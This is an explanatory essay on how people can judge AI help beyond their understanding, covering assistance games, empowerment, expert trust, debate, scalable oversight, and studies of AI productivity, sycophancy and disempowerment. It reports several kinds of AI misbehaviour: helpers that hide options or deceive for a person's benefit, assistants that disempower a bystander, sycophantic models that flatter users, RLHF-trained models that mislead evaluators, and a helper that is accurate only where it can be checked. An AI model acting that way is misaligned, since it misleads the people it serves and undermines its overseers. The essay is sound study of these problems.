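The helper may also want to learn what the person prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and the helper must later choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics. The helper can make one of her two options look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This is a small deception for her benefit, and it is unnecessary if she can tell the helper what she wants.

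Finally, she may make better decisions with less information. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much. A short summary says only which is better, so she expects the better setting to be worth 4. Suppose her chance of choosing correctly rises with the difference in value she expects, *d*, according to the standard formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*). With the summary, she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and she gets 3.86 on average, so the helper should give her the summary. The gain is tiny and depends on the assumption that people are careless when little is at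 stake, but the same reasoning would apply to any principal who gets confused by details.

They then simulated a shopper choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The shopper could see the first number for every product, and the helper could see the second for only two of them. The helper could hide products from her. When the shopper chose almost at random, the helper did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. As she became more rational, hiding so many products began to waste what she knew. When the helper had no private information, it gained nothing by hiding products.

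No one has overruled the shopper with one product left. She still chooses, and she could go on believing that she was in charge. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the helper's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are, even when the helper hides some of them. But a person who could not understand a superhuman helper's plans would probably not know its policy for showing them to her either.

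### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for a version of the building game Minecraft in which the person's goal is one of more than 10^400 possible houses. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the helper doesn't. Both gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

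The method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. AlphaZero was given the rules for winning, but the Minecraft helper has to guess what the person wants to build. A neural network therefore predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the helper uses these predictions to plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to train the helper. Simulations that built as efficiently as they could were poor imitations of real people. They had finished about 80% of a house after three minutes, while real people had finished 25%. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. This simulated builder needed about 245 actions per house alone and 179 with the helper, which built 26% of the house. A second helper, trained to copy an expert human assistant,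 built only 3% and saved the builder almost no actions.

Real people then tested the helpers. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two AI helpers and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the new helper's average rating was 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the copying helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The new helper also significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break. People were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

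This is good evidence that machines can play assistance games with far more varied goals than before. We can learn little from it about principals who cannot judge the help, because the blueprint let people see at once whether a block was in the wrong place. Being able to see this also made their corrections useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a chatbot for fooling the raters. Under the proposed method, a chatbot that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing if the judge could detect the failure. For instance, a coding assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that its user would never notice, if the judge had hidden tests for them. The judge,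 rather than the user, would need to be able to assess the help.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Another group of models avoids the question of what the person wants. The helper tries to increase her power to affect what happens, and leaves it to her to use that power. The usual measure is empowerment, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define for a state *s* as

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = max [*H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)]

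*A* is a sequence of actions she might take, and *S*′ is the state she ends up in. *H* measures uncertainty, so the expression in brackets is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about where she ends up. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A woman who can get to four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and a helper that opens the way to four more gives her 3 bits. A second door into a room she can already enter doesn't increase her empowerment.

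Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person on a grid, trapped by blocks that only the helper could move. When she started in the centre and the helper knew that her goal was one of two places, inferring the goal worked best, and she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. But when her real goal was not one of the two places, she reached it only 55% of the time, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of it. She would then wait beside the block for ever, which gave the helper no further clue. A helper that maximised her empowerment got her there every time, though it took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues also found that a simplified version helped real people land a spacecraft successfully more often in a difficult game.

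Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in more complicated settings, including a cooperative cooking game. Their measure, effective empowerment, adds up the influence of the person's actions over time, given how she actually behaves:

*E*_effective = E[Σ γ^*t* *I*(*a*_*t*; *s*⁺ | *s*_*t*)]

Here *a*_*t* is her action at time *t*, *s*⁺ is a later state, and γ gives less weight to influence in the distant future. They compare the helper to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter and doesn't choose the outcome for her.

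They also prove that increasing effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level for how well a person does on average, if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that she pursues her goals fairly rationally, that she could eventually reach any state, and that her goals are equally likely to lie anywhere among the possible states. The last of these is still an assumption about what she wants, and it may be wrong for a particular person. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, might want a helper to put cigarettes out of her reach, even though that would reduce the number of states she could bring about.

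Empowerment also counts effects that the person helped does not understand. Suppose a helper gives her a thousand unlabelled buttons, each with a different, lasting effect on the world. By Du and colleagues' formula, she has gained about ten bits of empowerment (log₂ 1,000). If she presses buttons at random, her effective empowerment from each press is also about ten bits, because anyone who knew which button she had pressed could predict the effect. But she could not use the buttons to get anything she wanted. Myers and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that she chooses fairly rationally, which requires her to know roughly what her actions will do. The model therefore still requires her to be able to judge her own options, even though she does not have to tell the helper her goals.

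### Whose power, and over what

A helper can also increase one person's power by reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three simulated agents on a small grid with walls and movable boxes: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, each trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its own future than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

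| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander lost power: maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost power: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants aimed to harm the bystander, but some blocked its way with boxes, and one stood on its goal for the rest of the episode. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated its movements as interference. The empowering assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because when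 they estimated the user's power they already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

An assistant that acts at random is a strange baseline, because it may free a trapped bystander by accident. Some of the disempowerment in the table may therefore mean only that the assistant didn't give help the bystander would otherwise have got by luck. The freezing is harder to excuse, because the assistant actively stopped the bystander from moving.

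Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They weighted the two equally, but admit that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

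In all these models, the designers decide whose power counts and how much. They also decide how far ahead to look (three steps, in Yang and colleagues' experiments) and which differences between states matter. This last choice can largely determine what the helper does. Suppose a helper lets the council set each of the town's thousand streetlights to white or yellow. There are 2^1,000 possible arrangements, so the council gains a thousand bits of empowerment. The power to decide whether the river floods adds only one bit, so a helper that followed the formula alone would give up control of the river to keep control of two streetlights.

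Designers could correct this by giving floods more weight, but they would then be deciding what matters to the town. They could instead have the helper ask the councillors, who can say that they care more about floods than streetlights without understanding the helper's plans. But the helper would then be relying on the councillors' judgment of their own goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also be leaving out the people in a village downstream, who might give a different answer.

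## How can people judge help that they do not understand?

The councillors can say that they care more about floods than streetlights, but to choose between the flood plans they also have to decide whether to believe the helper's figures. People are often in a similar position with doctors and mechanics, and they have several ways of coping. Most of these rely at some point on someone who knows about as much as the expert, but there would be no such person to check a superhuman helper.

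### Good reasons to trust someone else's reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, even if she could never understand the expert's reasons herself. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that no amount of work would let him understand the evidence for relativity, but he still thought it rational to believe in relativity. He argued that if rational belief required understanding the evidence, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person would understand a smaller share of what was known.

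Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose results appeared in an article with 99 authors. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. No one could have done the whole experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

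A patient who doubts her doctor can ask other doctors, but Hardwig points out that she is then relying on more experts. She can raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether her objections are good. She may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert if she suspects that the expert is biased or lying. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter less between colleagues, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover any bias.

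This defence does not require any human to understand the helper. The council could have good reasons to think that the helper had good reasons for its second plan. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the particle experiment, the chain ends with dozens of physicists, who can catch many of each other's mistakes. For the second plan, it ends with the helper alone, so the council would need grounds for trusting the helper that did not come from its peers.

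### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople do better when they assess the experts than when they try to settle the question themselves, but it argues that philosophers should give up Goldman's problem.

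A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A superhuman helper could probably out-argue the council's engineer whether or not its plan was good, so the council couldn't judge the plan by who won the argument.

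The agreement of other experts counts for less than people tend to think. Let *H* be the claim that the second plan works, and suppose that experts *X* and *Y* both believe it. The odds on *H* should then change by a factor of

[P(*X* believes *H* | *H*) / P(*X* believes *H* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H*) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, not *H*)]

Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and the council starts at even odds. *X*'s opinion multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the council's confidence to 80%. If *Y* worked independently, his opinion multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises it to 94%. But if *Y* believes whatever *X* believes, his opinion multiplies the odds by 1, and the council should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that this also holds if *Y* follows *X* only some of the time, provided he is as likely to follow *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right.

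A thousand copies of the helper would therefore add little or nothing to the judgment of one, and different AI systems trained on much the same data might not add much more. A weaker expert can still help if he sometimes notices mistakes that the helper missed. The town's engineer, for example, might understand only a tenth of the plan but find an error in that part.

Credentials come from examiners who can mark the answers, so people could examine a superhuman helper only on questions whose answers they can check. Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The council can find out who profits from the helper, but will have much more difficulty finding out what aims the helper picked up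 in training.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people could work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of tens of thousands.

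A track record is the kind of evidence that remains most useful when the helper is more capable than every human expert, because people can see whether a predicted eclipse happens without knowing any astronomy. But a track record covers only what people have been able to check. A helper with bad aims would have good reason to be accurate about anything people would eventually see for themselves, while misleading them about the rest.

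### Paying for repairs

Economists have studied sellers who know better than their customers what the customers need. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for what these sellers provide. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. For example, a driver whose car starts again after a mechanic replaces the engine knows that the repair worked, but not whether she needed a new engine.

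Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (doing too little), overtreatment (doing too much) and overcharging (billing for work not done). They cite a Swiss finding that the average person is a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major operations.

Simple safeguards stop some of this. If the driver pays only when the car works, the garage has no reason to do too little, but it can make a small repair and bill her for a large one. If she asks to see the replaced part, the garage can't bill her for a part it never changed, but it may replace one that still worked. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep sellers honest if at least one of these safeguards holds, customers are alike, and it is much cheaper to have the same expert diagnose and treat the problem. For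 example, a garage that made the same profit on small and large repairs would gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how hard it is for them to wait or get a second opinion, and find that there is always some fraud in their model.

These safeguards act on the seller's motives, so they don't require an expert as good as the seller. They do require a seller who cares about being paid and a result the buyer can see. The driver finds out at once whether her car starts, but the council could wait decades to find out whether its flood plan works. If the council agreed to pay the helper only after ten years without a serious flood, it would probably pay even for a worthless plan, and the helper might not care about the fee anyway.

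Separating diagnosis from treatment is another safeguard. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of keeping pharmacies separate from doctors, so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. The council could ask one AI system how serious the flood risk is and use another to reduce it. This would do little good if the two systems were copies of each other, or if the same company sold both.

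### Waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz were more hopeful than Weber that legislators can control expert officials. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, summarises their 1984 account of the US Congress. Congress can oversee agencies by "police patrol", which means reading their documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. It can also set up "fire alarms", by giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, and then wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because they take less of legislators' time and effort and direct them to problems that their voters care about.

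People who complain may be lying, or may want something different from what the legislators want. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, model a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal after an informed outsider tells her that it is better or worse than the existing policy. Four things can help her learn from him:

- He will pay a penalty if she catches him lying.
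- Someone else may verify what he says.
- He probably wants the same outcome as she does.
- Somebody who knows the facts has done something costly. For example, an agency that went to great expense to propose a change probably expects the change to be a large one.

If none of these holds, she learns nothing, and delegating to the agency amounts to abdicating.

A penalty can make a complaint informative even when the person complaining is selfish. Suppose a farmer tells the council that the second plan has dried up his well. The council fines liars £10,000 and would catch a false complaint three times in ten, so lying would cost him £3,000 on average. If he would gain only £2,000 from stopping the plan, he would expect to lose money by lying, and the council can believe him. If he would gain £50,000, the fine is too small to deter a lie, and the council should inspect the well.

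The farmer doesn't have to understand the plan to know that his well is dry. Complaints therefore remain useful however much more the helper understands, as long as people notice the harm and connect it with the helper. If the trees in the park started dying, though, the townspeople would notice but might blame a fungus instead of the helper.

Lupia and McCubbins's outsider also knows more than the farmer, because he can tell whether the whole proposal is better than the existing policy. Nobody in the town could make that judgment about the second plan. Effort would be a poor signal too, since a superhuman helper might find nearly everything easy. The council would probably need another AI system to provide an alarm that understood the plan.

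### Proofs that a simple program can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for judging a superhuman helper, because the helper can supply evidence that a far weaker checker can test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

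To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The part of the program that checks the steps is small enough for people to inspect. Checking requires no mathematical insight, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. A proof that depended on a sign error would fail. If the proof passes, someone who cannot follow any of it can still be confident that the theorem is true as stated.

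This is judging by proxy, but the proxy is much less capable than the mathematician whose work it checks. So a checker doesn't always need to be as capable as the expert.

People still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches what they meant. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers belong to a type that has no negatives, so a formula copied from a textbook can become a different claim. An author could also define a kind of object so strictly that no such object exists, and then prove anything about every object of that kind. The checker would accept the proof because it is valid. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof but may still require an expert.

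On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). A proof checker could not determine whether the formal definitions matched what physicists mean by such a theory. The committee also objected that earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). This objection was about fairness and could hold even if the proof were flawless.

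People must also judge whether a theorem matters, because a pointless one passes the checker as easily as an important one. With 722 manuscripts to choose from, mathematicians have to decide which are worth months of study. They could ask an AI system to choose for them, but they couldn't use a proof checker to find out whether it had chosen well.

Some answers outside pure mathematics are also hard to find but easy to confirm. In 2000 the US adopted a standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, a way of protecting online communications, that depended on unexplained "seed" numbers from the National Security Agency. Some people suspected a back door. People looking for the seeds' source had followed an employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the source in under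 half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

A programmer can confirm this by running the generator from the right starting point and checking whether it produces the published seeds. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he explained in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). Each seed is 160 bits long, so a false account would have almost no chance of producing one. People can therefore check the answer without knowing how Claude found it, but they still have to judge what it implies, which is that a back door is much less plausible than before.

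The second flood plan has no such test. A formal proof could show that the river stays within its banks in a mathematical model of the valley, but the valley might not behave like the model. The proof might still be very useful to the council. It might show that the plan works if the ground upstream absorbs water at a certain rate, which the town's engineer could measure. He would then have to ask what else the model had left out.

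### Debate before a weaker judge

The council could also ask a second AI system to attack the plan. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a formal version of this in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which of them was more truthful and useful. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in the plan when the other debater points it out.

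The mathematical argument for debate resembles the analysis of a game like chess. The possible claims and replies form a tree too large for anyone to read, but a single debate follows one path through it, and the judge needs to check only the end of that path. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide any problem in the class PSPACE. The same judge could decide only problems in NP by checking a written proof from one system, and most computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class.

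Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A program given six pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program was correct 88.9% of the time.

Later experiments used language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. These judges lacked information that the debaters could quote to them. A superhuman helper's principals would often lack the ability to follow its reasoning, and that ability is harder to supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found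 mixed results when the judge was a weaker model that had the same information as the debaters.

A dishonest debater can also exploit complexity. It can give an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed new rules to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

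1. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim up in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can check.

The estimator now only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, rather than locate the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without needing much more computing power than its opponent.

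The proof assumes that the judge is reliable about the smallest claims and that the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities for the smaller claims would not greatly change the conclusion. Many arguments are not stable. Suppose the second plan works only if a hundred independent things all go right. The plan has a 90% chance of working if each thing has a 99.9% chance of going right, but only a 37% chance if each has a 99% chance. A debate might not reveal which case is true, so the helper could be right about the plan and still be unable to show it.

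Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen grows. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees or tries to catch the other, and assumed that skill at each game rises steadily with general ability between a floor and a ceiling. They then considered a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles Goldman's suggestion that experts with good track records can vouch for other experts.

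They measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker chess player can expect to score about one point in eleven games. With the same gap, oversight had a 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer was looking for a hidden flaw in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. Larger gaps gave lower rates. These are simple games, and the estimates rest on the models of the time, but the results give little reason to expect that a chain of weaker overseers could by itself control a superhuman helper.

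Debate may help the council more by bringing out side effects than by checking the flood figures. If the second plan would kill the trees in the park, an opposing system would have a reason to say so, and the councillors would know how much they cared about the trees. The helper would then no longer decide alone what to disclose. But this depends on the opponent trying to win, and two copies of the same system might both leave out the trees.

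### One town and one river

Even with all these methods, the council would have trouble judging a plan whose success shows only after decades. It could ask the helper for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as that the river will now peak 30 centimetres lower after heavy rain than it used to. A wet winter would test this, and a run of correct predictions would be much better evidence than a few dry years. However, the council would still depend on the helper's theory to infer from ordinary rain how the plan would perform in the kind of storm that floods the town once in 25 years, and a plan could work well in one and fail in the other.

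After thirty years without a flood, the council would also not know what would have happened with the wall. Two hundred similar towns with the same problem could compare the plans without understanding either, by choosing at random which hundred built the wall and which hundred used the second plan. Over ten years, the towns with walls could expect about 20 serious floods between them and the others about 5. If the plans were equally good and the floods independent, a split at least that favourable to the second plan would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. But many of the largest things a superhuman helper might do, such as reorganising the world economy, would happen only once, with nothing to compare them to.

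Help might also change the standard people use to judge it. Suppose the second plan moves the centre of the town uphill, away from the river and the park. The children who grow up there never learn to love either, so nobody complains when the trees die. Thirty years later, a new council looks at the flood records and calls the plan a complete success, although the councillors who approved it would have been heartbroken. Those councillors could have recorded what they cared about when they approved the plan, so that their successors could see what had changed. The successors would still have to decide whether the town had lost something or outgrown it, and they would decide with values that the plan had helped to shape.

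## How well do people judge the help they get from AI today?

People who use AI systems today can judge the help they get more easily than the council can. They can often follow what the system did if they take the trouble, and they may find out within days whether it worked. If they still misjudge the help, it's probably not because the system understands more than they do. To catch such mistakes, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as how long a task took or whether the user got a question with a known answer right.

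### Saving time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 programmers on 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The programmers listed the tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

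Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers were experts on this code and could read anything the AI wrote. They had also reported the times that Becker and colleagues used to calculate the slowdown. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody could compare the two times for the same task.

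The sample was small, with sixteen programmers who knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI is useless in other settings or predict how later models would perform. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the conclusion that AI slows programmers down.

This was a sensible choice, because the slowdown may not have lasted. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A programmer who had said since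 early 2025 that AI saved him a fifth of his time might therefore have been wrong at first and right a year later, without getting any better at judging AI's help.

However, METR (2026) regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In addition, programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

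The programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would help most, even if they could not say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 12% where programmers had expected it to help substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either improves on working alone.

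AI can also save people time without helping them much. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects estimates of speed to be higher than estimates of value, because people may use AI to speed up tasks that matter little. It gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without AI but isn't very important to the project.

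### Taking advice

Advice about a family quarrel can't be judged by timing a task, and people who ask for it usually hope for a particular answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

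They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

Participants whose behaviour the model endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" after discussing a real conflict, and 43% and 62% more after discussing imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 10% in the real conflicts and by 21% and 28% in the imagined ones. Yet they rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective"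 or "fair". People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

This is good evidence that people mistake agreement for quality, but weaker evidence that the flattered participants ended up further from the truth, at least in the third experiment, where nobody had established who was right. The critical model was designed to criticise participants' behaviour, so its replies may have led some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

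Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or
3. her actions, or actions taken on her behalf, are misaligned with her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that doesn't reflect her values, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill or deferring to someone doesn't by itself count as disempowerment on their definition. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered, and neither is a patient who follows good medical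 advice.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because it is seldom possible to tell someone's values from a transcript. For instance, they counted a conversation as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion, or if the user systematically left moral judgments to it or handed over decisions in many areas of life. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of those given by human graders.

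Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When they included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. They also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message written by the AI, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

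These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates of actual disempowerment are probably underestimates, because users who regret taking advice may not return to tell the AI.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. They also became more common in the sample over the year, though Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. One possible reason is that fewer people left ratings to complain about simple failures as models improved.

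The high ratings don't prove that people judged badly. A man who asks an AI how to reply to his girlfriend and sends exactly what it suggests risks letting it distort his actions, but the suggestion may have been excellent. The ratings also came only from people who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because Sharma and colleagues counted regret as a sign of the second kind of harm. But the difference also makes sense, since someone whose message has ended a relationship knows that something went wrong, while someone whom an AI has convinced that the police are following her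 may be grateful for the warning.

### Checking answers and reports

Mistaken approval does more damage when companies train AI systems on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company collects people's ratings of answers, trains one model to predict the ratings, and trains another to produce answers that score well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this did to two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to check. The training left the models about as accurate as before, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

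| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
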